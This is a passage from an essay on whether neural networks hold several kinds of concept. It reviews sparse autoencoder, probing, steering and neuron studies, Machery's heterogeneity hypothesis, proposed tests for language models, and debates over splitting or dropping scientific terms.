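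*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixed record of autoencoders by what researchers use them for. In detection and steering, the researcher chooses a concept beforehand, and simpler methods usually work better. In one study the paper reviews, Kantamneni and colleagues set 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a dictionary's elements did no better than those that used the activations directly. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary only approximates the activations, so it loses some information.

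Autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for. Movva and colleagues used them to suggest what makes people engage with news headlines and what distinguishes the two parties' speeches in the US Congress.

This difference in usefulness doesn't imply that the methods find different concepts. Suppose a dictionary element leads a researcher to notice speeches that criticise Congress for inaction. The researcher could label some speeches by whether they do this and train a probe on them. If the probe and the element then picked out the same new speeches, the dictionary would simply have been better for finding the concept, and the probe might still be better for detecting it.

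### The shape that each design assumes

Different sparse autoencoders also find different concepts in the same model. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that this is partly because the rule that determines when an element is active also determines the shape of the region where it is active. An element can match a concept only if the concept's activations fit a region of that shape.

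| Design | When an element is active | What the design assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Its own score passes a threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from everything else |
| TopK | Its score is among the k highest | Each concept lies in its own range of angles, and all concepts need the same number of elements |
| SpaDE | Its stored point is close to the activation, compared with other elements' points | Distance separates the concepts |

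Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle concepts that the other designs miss. They first tested all four designs on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. Some clusters lay near the centre, surrounded by others, so no straight line could separate them from the rest. Hindupur and colleagues scored elements with F1, which Zhang and colleagues also used to match elements to concepts. The best ReLU and JumpReLU elements reached a perfect 1 for an outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 for one near the centre, while SpaDE reached 1 for both.

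In another test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder could account for 80% of the variation within a cluster only if k, the fixed number of active elements, was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more elements for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues made these clusters themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to find, yet the designs still produced different results. Differences between dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that a network has several kinds of concept.

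The tests also show that if real networks store concepts in different shapes, a definition based on one design would exclude some of them. There is some evidence that they do. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech varied in different numbers of dimensions, and flat boundaries separated some of them better than others. Hindupur's group calls this "heterogeneity", but it is much milder than the heterogeneity Machery has in mind, because clusters with 6 and 30 dimensions differ only in degree, unlike a prototype and a theory.

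The design of an autoencoder affects the relations between concepts as well. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much two elements interact by multiplying three quantities:

interaction = overlap of directions × how often both are active × average product of their amounts when both are active

If the directions of two elements overlap by 0.5, both elements are active on 10% of inputs, and the product of their amounts averages 4 on those inputs, their interaction is 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2. If the elements are never active together, their interaction is 0, however similar their directions are. In autoencoders trained on a small language model, more constrained designs left less overlap between elements that were active together. So a researcher who finds that the directions for "red" and "orange" overlap can't assume that the overlap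 reflects how the network relates the two colours.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even with a fixed design, the researcher has to choose how many elements the dictionary has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether making the dictionary large enough would yield the right units. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and each unit is atomic, meaning that it can't be broken down further.

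"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by comparing dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. It moved elements from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed activations better. Elements with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary generally improved it, so they carried information it had missed. Of the 1,536 elements in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions were especially poor on text that activated that element.

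Leask and colleagues tested whether elements are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 elements. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein combined directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with E. A language model given descriptions of an element's parts picked the right element from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

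Some of these combinations, like the earlier red-cube feature, arise because training rewards an autoencoder for using few elements. The simpler directions also resembled the elements of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the network. This suggests that dictionaries of different sizes often describe the same information at different levels of detail, which fits the poor-instruments reading.

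But the simpler directions accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large dictionary's directions. The rest may be noise, or something specific to Einstein that no combination of general properties captures. Leask's group doesn't know whether canonical units exist, and advises researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

### Concepts as curves

Some of the disagreement may arise because dictionaries use straight directions to describe curved structures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values have a natural order, such as days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for each of these concepts lie along a curve or a curved surface, called a manifold. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop. When the researchers moved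 an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model does.

An autoencoder can represent a loop efficiently with a few elements that together span the space containing the loop, or it can cover the loop with many elements, each active on one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama and found that all five produced an inefficient mixture of the two. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some elements that responded to a particular last digit and others that responded to a particular decade.

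This could explain why steering with a single element often works badly. Suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). If a dictionary has an element for Tuesday that points in Tuesday's direction, adding it to a Monday activation gives:

(1, 0) + (0.62, 0.78) = (1.62, 0.78)

This point is off the circle, 1.80 from the centre, and its angle is halfway to Tuesday's. To reach Tuesday, the researcher would need to add the difference between the two days, (−0.38, 0.78).

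Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different elements. Curves could also explain this, because a circle can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways, so two dictionaries may look different and still describe the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to regroup related elements by looking at which tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active on its own. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Grouping elements by the similarity of their directions worked much less well. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as an unreliable workaround until researchers have tools for finding curves directly.

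This is the best evidence that dictionaries disagree because the instruments are poor, since one structure in the model accounts for the different fragments in the dictionaries. But the researchers mostly chose concepts that one would expect to form curves, and "baseball" or "refusal" may be different. They also did not test whether curvature explains the low steering scores in AxBench.

If they are right, a single definition of "concept" could still work, but it could not be "a direction in activation space". In their mathematical model, an activation is a sum of points from a few curves or surfaces, and an ordinary direction is the simplest case.

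### The renewed case for single neurons

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for people to study, since many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Recent work has challenged this view.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately, provide as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder does. They then used these neurons to trace circuits.

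Neurons have an important advantage over dictionary elements as a common standard. The network's structure determines its neurons, so two researchers who study the same model will always have the same list, whereas dictionary elements can vary with the dictionary's size, design and random initialization. If most neurons are also easy to interpret, much of the disagreement between dictionaries could come from needlessly replacing units that were already clear.

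But the evidence for neurons doesn't yet establish a single kind of concept. A set of features is sparse if only a few of them produce most of the effect at a time, so a set of neurons could be sparse even if each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as unrelated, as in the dispute about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. The name they give a neuron can depend on the pictures they use, as with the neuron named both "pool table" and "horse". A neuron that is easy to interpret could also be part of something larger. If seven neurons each responded to a different day of the week, researchers could easily interpret each one without seeing that the days form a loop.

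### Results that separate the two readings

To show that there are several targets, researchers would need a result like the two-unit network. For a single concept, they would need to find one unit that predicts the concept best, however much they improved the probe, and a different unit that controls the output. They would also need to show that changing the first unit doesn't affect the output. Arad's elements come closest, but those with high input scores and those with high output scores are mostly in different layers, and the study didn't match them by concept.

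If changing only the instrument made the disagreement disappear, that would be evidence for a single target. Jørgensen and Hansen nearly did this, but they changed the concepts along with the labels. A cleaner test would relabel the elements, keep all 500 AxBench concepts and check whether the elements that best detect each concept also steer towards it. Researchers could also test Bhalla's explanation by steering along a curve for some of the same concepts. If neither change closed the gap between reading and steering, poor instruments would be a much less likely explanation.

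For dictionaries, the evidence so far favors the view that methods disagree because they are poor instruments. Different designs give different results even when researchers have planted the concepts themselves, and in Llama several designs split the same curves into pieces. The gap between reading a concept and steering with it is harder to blame on poor instruments, because a network can represent a word without being about to produce it.

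## Do neural networks hold different kinds of concept of the same thing?

A language model may know that tomatoes are usually red, savoury and served in salads. It may also know that botanists count them as fruits because they develop from flowers and contain seeds. Machery would suspect that a person who knew both things had two concepts of tomatoes, a prototype and a theory. Comparing probes with dictionaries doesn't show whether a model also has two, because that depends on how the model organises what it knows about tomatoes.

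Researchers could apply both of Machery's criteria for separate concepts to a network experimentally. For connection, they would test whether using one body of information makes another body of information about the same thing easier to use. For coordination, they would test whether the model accepts both judgments when the two bodies of information lead to conflicting ones.

### Two tests for a language model

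To test whether a model's prototype and theory of tomatoes are connected, a researcher could ask it whether tomatoes go well in a salad, then ask a botanical question and measure the probability it assigns to the right answer. The word "tomatoes" alone might raise that probability, so the researcher would also need a neutral first question for comparison, such as how to spell the word. Suppose the right botanical answer has a probability of 0.6 after the spelling question. If it also has 0.6 after the salad question, using the prototype has not helped the model use the theory. A rise to 0.8 would suggest that the two are connected.

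A more direct test would change the model's activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Researchers could similarly try to erase information about how tomatoes typically look and taste, and see whether the model gets worse at answering botanical questions about them. If its answers stayed as good, the model could use the botanical information without the rest, though this might also be true of two parts of one concept.

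To test coordination, a researcher needs a case in which the two bodies of information lead to different answers. A model might answer that tomatoes are not a fruit in a conversation about cooking, and that they are in a conversation about botany. Because these answers come from separate conversations, the researcher must present both to the model in one conversation and check whether it retracts either. Models tend to agree with their users, so the test should include some pairs of sentences that nobody should accept together, such as "Tomatoes are a metal" and "Tomatoes are not a metal". Tomatoes are also a poor example, because people have argued online about whether they are a fruit and the model may just repeat the argument.

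The two verdicts also have to be about the same thing. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tests whether models correctly interpret ambiguous names such as "apple", which can mean a fruit or a company. A model that has both readings has two concepts, but of different things.

No published study appears to have used either test to count a language model's concepts, or given a model Machery and Seppälä's tomato sentences. Even how language models acquire and generalise category knowledge is underexplored, according to *LECAT* (2026).

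*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) may be the nearest thing to a coordination test. It reports models' answers to a story like Keil's, in which doctors make a raccoon look and smell like a skunk. One answer was that the animal is still a raccoon because its genes have not changed, and another was that it looks like a skunk but is genetically a raccoon, and is therefore both. The second answer gives two conflicting verdicts, like those many people accepted for the tomato sentences. But it begins with the caveat that the question depends on how one defines a skunk and a raccoon, so the model may be applying two standards to one body of knowledge.

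### Category membership and similarity

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) comes closest to comparing two kinds of knowledge about the same categories inside a network. It starts from Sloman's 1998 finding that people who learn that birds have a certain hormone are more willing to conclude that robins have it than that penguins do, even when they agree that penguins are birds. This is puzzling because the conclusion should follow for both, since both are birds.

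Rodriguez and colleagues asked four language models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" The property was invented, so the models had to rely on what they knew about the categories. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and half with something outside it. Non-members were sometimes more similar to the category than members were. For example, by a measure based on people's judgments, bees are more similar to birds in general (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

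The models' answers matched category membership for 79% to 90% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On average, the models extended the property to members of a category even when the members were not very similar to the category, but they did so more readily for more similar members. So knowledge of both membership and similarity affected the answers, and membership usually had more influence.

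Rodriguez and colleagues then searched each model's activations for the parts that determined its answer. Their method looks for a subspace whose contents can be swapped between two inputs with the expected effect on the output. The subspaces they found reflected both membership and similarity, and they concluded that the two are "entangled" in the models.

This is some evidence against separate concepts, because if a model had them, we might expect researchers to be able to swap one without the other. However, researchers use this method to look for whatever carries the answer, and two separate concepts could both contribute to that. Knowing that penguins are birds is also not much of a theory in the psychologists' sense, since it involves no causal knowledge.

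### Copying words and copying meanings

The clearest dissociation in language models is in how they copy text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the bird name "waxwing" might become "w", "ax" and "wing". Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and earlier researchers had found heads that copy text one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words by their meaning.

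They gave a model a random string of tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string followed by "w", so that the natural continuation was "ax". They then replaced the first half with other random tokens to make a version with nothing to copy. They inserted a single head's output from the original into this version, at the position just before the final "w". If this made "ax" more probable, the head was carrying information about a token two places ahead, and therefore probably about the whole word. They scored every head by its average effect over 1,024 names and terms. To find the heads that copy token by token, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

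Few heads scored high on both measures. Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. The table shows the results for the language model Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without the meaning-copying heads | Without the token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Much worse |
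| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of Llama-2-7b's token-copying heads, the model paraphrased a passage it would normally have copied exactly. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves people able to grasp a word's meaning but not its spelling or sound. One patient, for example, read "canary" as "parrot".

The meaning-copying heads also seem to work across languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

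Two other models gave similar results. In one of them, OLMo-2-7b, disabling the meaning-copying heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In a fourth model, Pythia-6.9b, disabling the token-copying heads damaged translation as well. Pythia was trained on much less text, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two routes may be partly fused.

This is good evidence of two processes, but not of two concepts of waxwings. One process carries the sequence "w", "ax", "wing", which is information about the word's spelling. Like tacit knowledge of syntax, such information is too specialised to be a concept on Machery's definition. The other process carries the meaning, but the experiment does not separate that meaning into a prototype and a theory. Researchers could try to separate them by looking for one set of heads that matters only for questions about what waxwings typically look like,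 and another that matters only for questions about why they look that way.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models can define a concept correctly but fail to use it. They argue that a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Language models may go wrong in ways that people don't, so a correct definition might be much weaker evidence that a model understands the concept.

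Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples and failed 40% of tasks that required producing or editing an example.

These failures could come from a consistent but mistaken understanding of the concept, or from conflicting ideas of it. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. The table compares the models' scores on this test and on classification. On both, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, so half the score is the rate of contradictions on this test and the rate of errors on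 classification.

| Model | Misclassification | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 |

The models misclassified examples at similar rates but differed greatly in how often they contradicted themselves. GPT-4o did so about a third of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes therefore look more like the result of one consistent misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, but their figures support this much better for some models than for others.

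Even GPT-4o's contradictions don't meet Machery's coordination criterion, because the model gave its two answers in separate queries and never had to choose between them. Many of the contradictions may also come from a lack of skill. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. A person with a single concept of rhyme might make the same mistake and recognise it. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability the task is meant to measure.

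If a model can state a definition but its classifications don't reflect it, the definition may not be available when the model classifies. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's classifications with and without its own definition in the prompt. They would also need to test newer models, since these seven date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Rules and remembered examples

An earlier paper, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, generalise by rules or by comparison with examples. The test can be illustrated with coloured shapes. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", and a blue square is called "wug". Someone who has learned the rule that colour determines the name will call a blue circle "wug". Someone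 who compares it with the examples could choose either name, because it has the same shape as one "dax" and the same colour as the "wug".

Chan and colleagues found that small transformers followed the rule when training had stored the names in their weights. When the examples were only in the prompt, the transformers chose the two names equally often, as if comparing examples. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even with examples in the prompt, but one with a billion parameters relied almost entirely on comparison.

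Unlike the people in Allen and Brooks's experiment, no network here had both a rule and a set of exemplars for the same category, because the small transformers that learned from their weights were not the ones that learned from the prompt. Examples in a prompt also don't count as a concept on Machery's definition, because they are more like something a person is looking at than something in long-term memory.

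Later results suggest that the difference between how models generalise from weights and from prompts is not fixed. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a pretrained model learned invented facts from its prompt or from further training that changed its weights. When it learned from the prompt, it was better at reversing the facts and much better at drawing conclusions from syllogisms. These tasks differ from Chan's, but here the prompt led to more logical generalisations.

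*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares instructions with examples inside a single model. A prompt can tell a model to give the opposite of each word, or show it pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short". The study identified the attention heads that carried information about the task in each case. Some mattered only for instructions, some only for examples, and some for both. This is closer to the evidence Machery needs, because one model represents the same task in two partly separate ways. But the model is representing a task rather than a category, and the information again comes from the prompt.

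Allen and Brooks's design would be a better test. Researchers could train a model on both a rule and practice cases, then test it on new cases where the two conflict. If resemblance to a practice case pulled the model towards the wrong answer, they could look for separate parts of the network that support the two answers.

### Several formats in one model

Some philosophers expect variety in networks because of how the networks are built. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that researchers shouldn't look for a single vehicle or format of representation. A direction in activation space can carry content, but so can the distance between two activations, much as the distance between two dots on a map represents the distance between two towns. Mallory adds that the distance carries content only if some part of the network uses it. Attention heads can do this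 because they compare activations. Older recurrent networks, which compress the whole text into one vector, have no such operation.

On this account, a model could store information about robins in two formats. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for the redness of the breast, and that a robin is (1, 2) and a sparrow is (0, 2). The 1 represents the robin's red breast, and the distance of 1 between the two activations represents how much robins differ from sparrows. This difference is relevant because format is one of the properties on Machery's list. But the two pieces of information are not independent, since changing the robin's redness to 0 also changes its distance from the sparrow to 0, so neither of Machery's criteria would count them as separate concepts.

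Activations can also have a sentence-like structure. Adding a vector for "cats" to a vector for "dogs" gives the same total whichever animal is chasing the other. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests a solution in which the network combines each word with its role before adding. If cats are 2, dogs are 3, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 2).

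McCoy and colleagues found that formulas of this kind closely approximate the activations of seven language models. One formula was fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This suggests that a model has one reusable element for scientists, much as atomists think people do. It doesn't show whether the model associates one kind of information with that element or several.

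Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also emphasise what unifies a model's knowledge. They think a model has a basic grasp of a concept when it connects the many ways something can appear. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. On their view, models build on such features by learning facts that connect them, and sometimes by finding a general principle behind the facts. If a model uses the same feature to recognise the bridge, to store facts about it and to apply general principles to it, then its factual and theoretical knowledge of the bridge would be attached to a single representation.

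They also describe "parallel mechanisms" in language models, which they take to show that the models' understanding is radically different from people's. But if Machery is right, people also have several ways of deciding whether something is a dog, so having several mechanisms for one task is not enough to make a model unlike a person.

Training can also replace one kind of knowledge with another. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts giving correct answers to new ones. Its internal complexity falls at the same time, which suggests that it has learned a general rule and can discard the memorised examples. Such a network has two kinds of knowledge about the same subject, but mostly at different times.

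### One representation for prototypes and exemplars

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that deep networks can reconcile prototype and exemplar theories in one learned representation. Suppose a network's first layer represents each animal by one number, with the dogs it has seen at 1 and 9 and the cats at 4 and 6. If the prototypes are the averages, both are 5, so comparing a new animal with them can't distinguish dogs from cats. Comparing it with exemplars works, since an animal at 8.8 is very close to the dog at 9.

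Now suppose the next layer computes each animal's distance from 5. Both dogs are then at 4, both cats are at 1, and the new animal is at 3.8, so it is closest to the dog exemplars and to the dog prototype. Once a layer has brought the members of each category together, the two theories make the same prediction, and we don't need to decide which one the network follows.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) provides some support from language models. The study used a model's representations of everyday things to sort those things into categories in two ways. Comparing them with prototypes gave the correct category 90.87% of the time, and comparing them with exemplars did so 87.46% of the time. The same representations therefore work well enough for both methods. But the researchers made the comparisons, and the model itself might use either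 method or neither.

Buckner's proposal also leaves out much of what Machery has in mind. In the example, the second layer no longer distinguishes the two dogs, so any memory of a particular dog would have to be stored elsewhere. The proposal also doesn't explain how causal knowledge would fit into the same representation.

It is also unclear whether models have default knowledge of the kind Machery requires. *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (Hill, 2024) proposes that the vector a model first assigns to a word reflects the word's prototypical meaning. The model uses this vector in every context, so it meets the default requirement almost literally. Later layers then mix in information from the surrounding text. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, an online post, contrasts this with people, who seem to have a core of meaning that stays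 fairly stable across tasks. Hill's proposal works best for words that are single tokens. A model that reads "waxwing" as three fragments has no initial vector for the bird and must assemble its meaning in later layers.

### Systems built to have several kinds of concept

Engineers have deliberately built some systems to store several kinds of concept. The computer scientist Antonio Lieto and his colleagues designed DUAL-PECCS, which categorises things from descriptions. Its entry for dogs has a prototype (brown, four legs, a tail, lives in a home), exemplars including Scooby-Doo, and a formal taxonomy in which dogs are mammals. The prototype and exemplars are represented in the same geometric space, with each exemplar as a point and the prototype as the centre of a region. The taxonomy is written in a logical language.

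*Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* proposes a procedure for adding theories to this system:

1. If the thing described is similar enough to a stored exemplar, the system uses the exemplar.
2. Otherwise, it compares the thing with the prototypes as well and picks whatever is closest.
3. If it picks a prototype, it checks whether the thing also fits the theory of that category. If the fit is too poor, the theory can override the prototype.

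The last step is meant for cases such as a dog made to look like a raccoon. Lieto proposed this step before he had finished adding the theories.

Lieto designed the system around the heterogeneity hypothesis, but Machery's criteria might count its whole entry for dogs as one concept. The prototype and the theory are linked to the same entry, so the system can go from one to the other. When they conflict, the procedure determines which one the system uses. They therefore seem to meet both criteria, even though they differ in content, process and format.

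Finding separate stores of information about dogs in a language model would not show that it has several concepts of dogs, because another part of the model might link the stores and settle conflicts between them. Researchers would have to look for that part too. They could first try their test on a system like Lieto's, where they know what is stored and can remove the links between stores and the rule that lets one override another. If the test gave the same result before and after the removal, they would have no reason to trust it on a language model.

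## When to split or drop a term, and how interpretability could do it

Suppose researchers found that a language model stores its prototype of tomatoes in one place and its theory of them in another. They would still have to decide whether to keep, split or drop the word "concept". Psychologists kept the word "memory" after dividing memory into several kinds, so finding several kinds of concept would not be enough to justify dropping the word. Machery's test is whether a term does more good than harm for a whole science, but a term may cause problems in only some discussions.

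### Dropping a word only where it causes trouble

Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, list twenty terms that people once expected to have a single meaning and now often define in several ways. They call a term fragmented when people find that it has several meanings, none of them privileged, and adopt different definitions for different purposes. They consider "species", "acid" and "intelligence" fairly clear cases of fragmentation, and "concept", "life" and "natural kind" more controversial ones.

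Biologists, for example, sometimes define a species as a group of organisms that interbreed and produce fertile offspring, and sometimes as a group that shares common descent. The interbreeding definition does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, but biologists still need it because interbreeding has shaped the evolution of many other organisms.

Taylor and Vickers expect most scientific terms to fragment. Scientists introduce a term when they know only a few of the things they will eventually use it to explain, then stretch it to cover new cases that are similar but not the same. "Feature", which has four uses in interpretability, seems to have fragmented this way.

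They recommend selective eliminativism, which means dropping a fragmented term in some discussions and keeping it in others. The case for dropping a term is stronger when it has more theoretical uses, because people are then more likely to mean different things by it. The case is also stronger when a conclusion depends heavily on the term.

One of their examples is "hard". Materials scientists may call something hard because it resists scratching, denting or breaking. Window glass is harder to scratch than copper but much easier to break, so an engineer choosing between them should ask about scratching or breaking and avoid the word "hard". The engineer can still use the word in conversation.

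A simpler remedy would be to keep the term and define it each time. Taylor and Vickers think this often fails, and they cite a dispute about classical electrodynamics. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that the theory is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot disagreed. They had slightly different versions of the theory in mind, and the difference determined whether it was consistent. Frisch had explained what he meant by "theory", but other philosophers still objected. Taylor and Vickers add that if a word needs a definition every time, the writer might as well use the definition alone.

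Taylor and Vickers also say that dropping a term unnecessarily does little harm, because people cannot misunderstand a word that nobody uses. But they can still misunderstand the words that replace it. One of Machery's replacements for "concept" is "prototype", which means an average to psychologists and a training picture to some interpretability researchers. Taylor and Vickers accept that narrower terms have no perfect definitions either, but reply that a definition only has to settle the point at issue. In a debate about whether chess is a sport, for example, it might only have to settle whether a sport requires physical skill. That is reasonable, but it relies on readers accepting stated definitions, and the electrodynamics case suggests that they often don't.

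Their approach suits interpretability because it doesn't require showing that concepts are not a natural kind. It also allows different verdicts for different sentences. For example, the word "concept" matters little in the title of a survey, but it matters a great deal when a bank tells a regulator that its model uses only permitted concepts.

Taylor and Vickers think selective eliminativism reduces the dispute between Machery and Weiskopf to a difference of emphasis. They overlook one of Machery's main reasons for dropping the word "concept", which is that it tempts psychologists to look for a unified theory. A textbook chapter called "Concepts" could do this even if none of its arguments depended on the word.

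### What brain scientists mean by "representation"

Whether scientists share a clear understanding of a term is partly an empirical question. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to study this for "representation". Of the 736 people who completed it, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

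Participants read about experiments that recorded how the brain responds to pictures of faces and other things. They then rated six descriptions of the brain's activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three of the descriptions were that the activity represents the picture, is about it or identifies it. The others were that it responds to the picture, processes it or carries information about it.

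In three of the four studies, Favela and Machery gave different participants different versions of the experiment:

| What differed | Effect on the use of "represents" |
|---|---|
| The response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area | None found |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no clear effect for neuroscientists |
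| Participants did or did not learn that a larger brain network uses the response | None found |

In the fourth study, a brain area that responds to faces also responded once to a house. Most philosophers who work on representation think that anything that can represent something can also misrepresent it. But on average, the neuroscientists and psychologists declined to say that the area had misrepresented the house.

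Nearly all participants said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular brain response was a representation, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". They were more willing to say that the brain responds, processes or carries information.

The participants' answers clustered around the middle of the scale instead of splitting into two camps, which suggests shared uncertainty more than rival meanings. Splitting a word helps when people have different clear meanings in mind, but helps less when they have no clear meaning. The participants may also have been right to hesitate, since a short description leaves out much that a scientist would want to know.

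Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation needs to be more precise, but did not choose between reforming and eliminating it. They have since become more tolerant of the word. In *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), a preprint about the same experiment, they said that researchers seem to use it in "unclear and confused ways". In the later *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, they say that eliminating it may be impractical and consider accepting some imprecise terms, as biologists have done with "gene". In a follow-up piece, described in a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), they argue that slightly different uses may even help people communicate across disciplines.

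In a commentary on the 2023 study, Richmond (2023) objects that its conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) develops a similar objection, that a term can be useful even if it doesn't help scientists sort things into categories. For example, disinformation researchers have borrowed models from virology by thinking of disinformation as a virus, although it isn't one. Terms can also suggest questions and help different laboratories understand each other's work. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa describe the ambiguity of "neural representation" as a sign of a science in progress.

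These are good reasons to keep "concept" in the name of a research area or in an opening question. They don't help a reader who reads that a model "has the concept of stripes", because that reader needs to know what counts as having it.

### Stating what a result shows

Joshi and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for making such claims precise. They want researchers to state three things:

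- **The estimand**, which is the quantity that would answer the question. It might be how accurately a linear probe can predict sentiment from layer 12 of a language model.
- **The intervention class**, which is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. It might be adding a certain direction to layer 12 at several strengths.
- **The equivalence class**, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

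For example, suppose every positive review in a collection is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant. A direction that separates the two groups might track sentiment, topic or a mixture of both. Adding positive reviews of restaurants would help distinguish these possibilities, but adding more reviews of the same kind would not.

Joshi and colleagues also sort claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They use sentiment to illustrate only the first level, so the other two examples here are adapted from their examples about other behaviour.

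**Association** is about which things occur together. If a probe on layer 12 predicts sentiment with 92% accuracy on new texts, researchers can say that sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents or computes it there.

**Intervention** concerns the effects of a change. If adding a direction makes a model's film reviews more positive, researchers have shown that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested, but not that the model normally uses that direction, that no other direction would work, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

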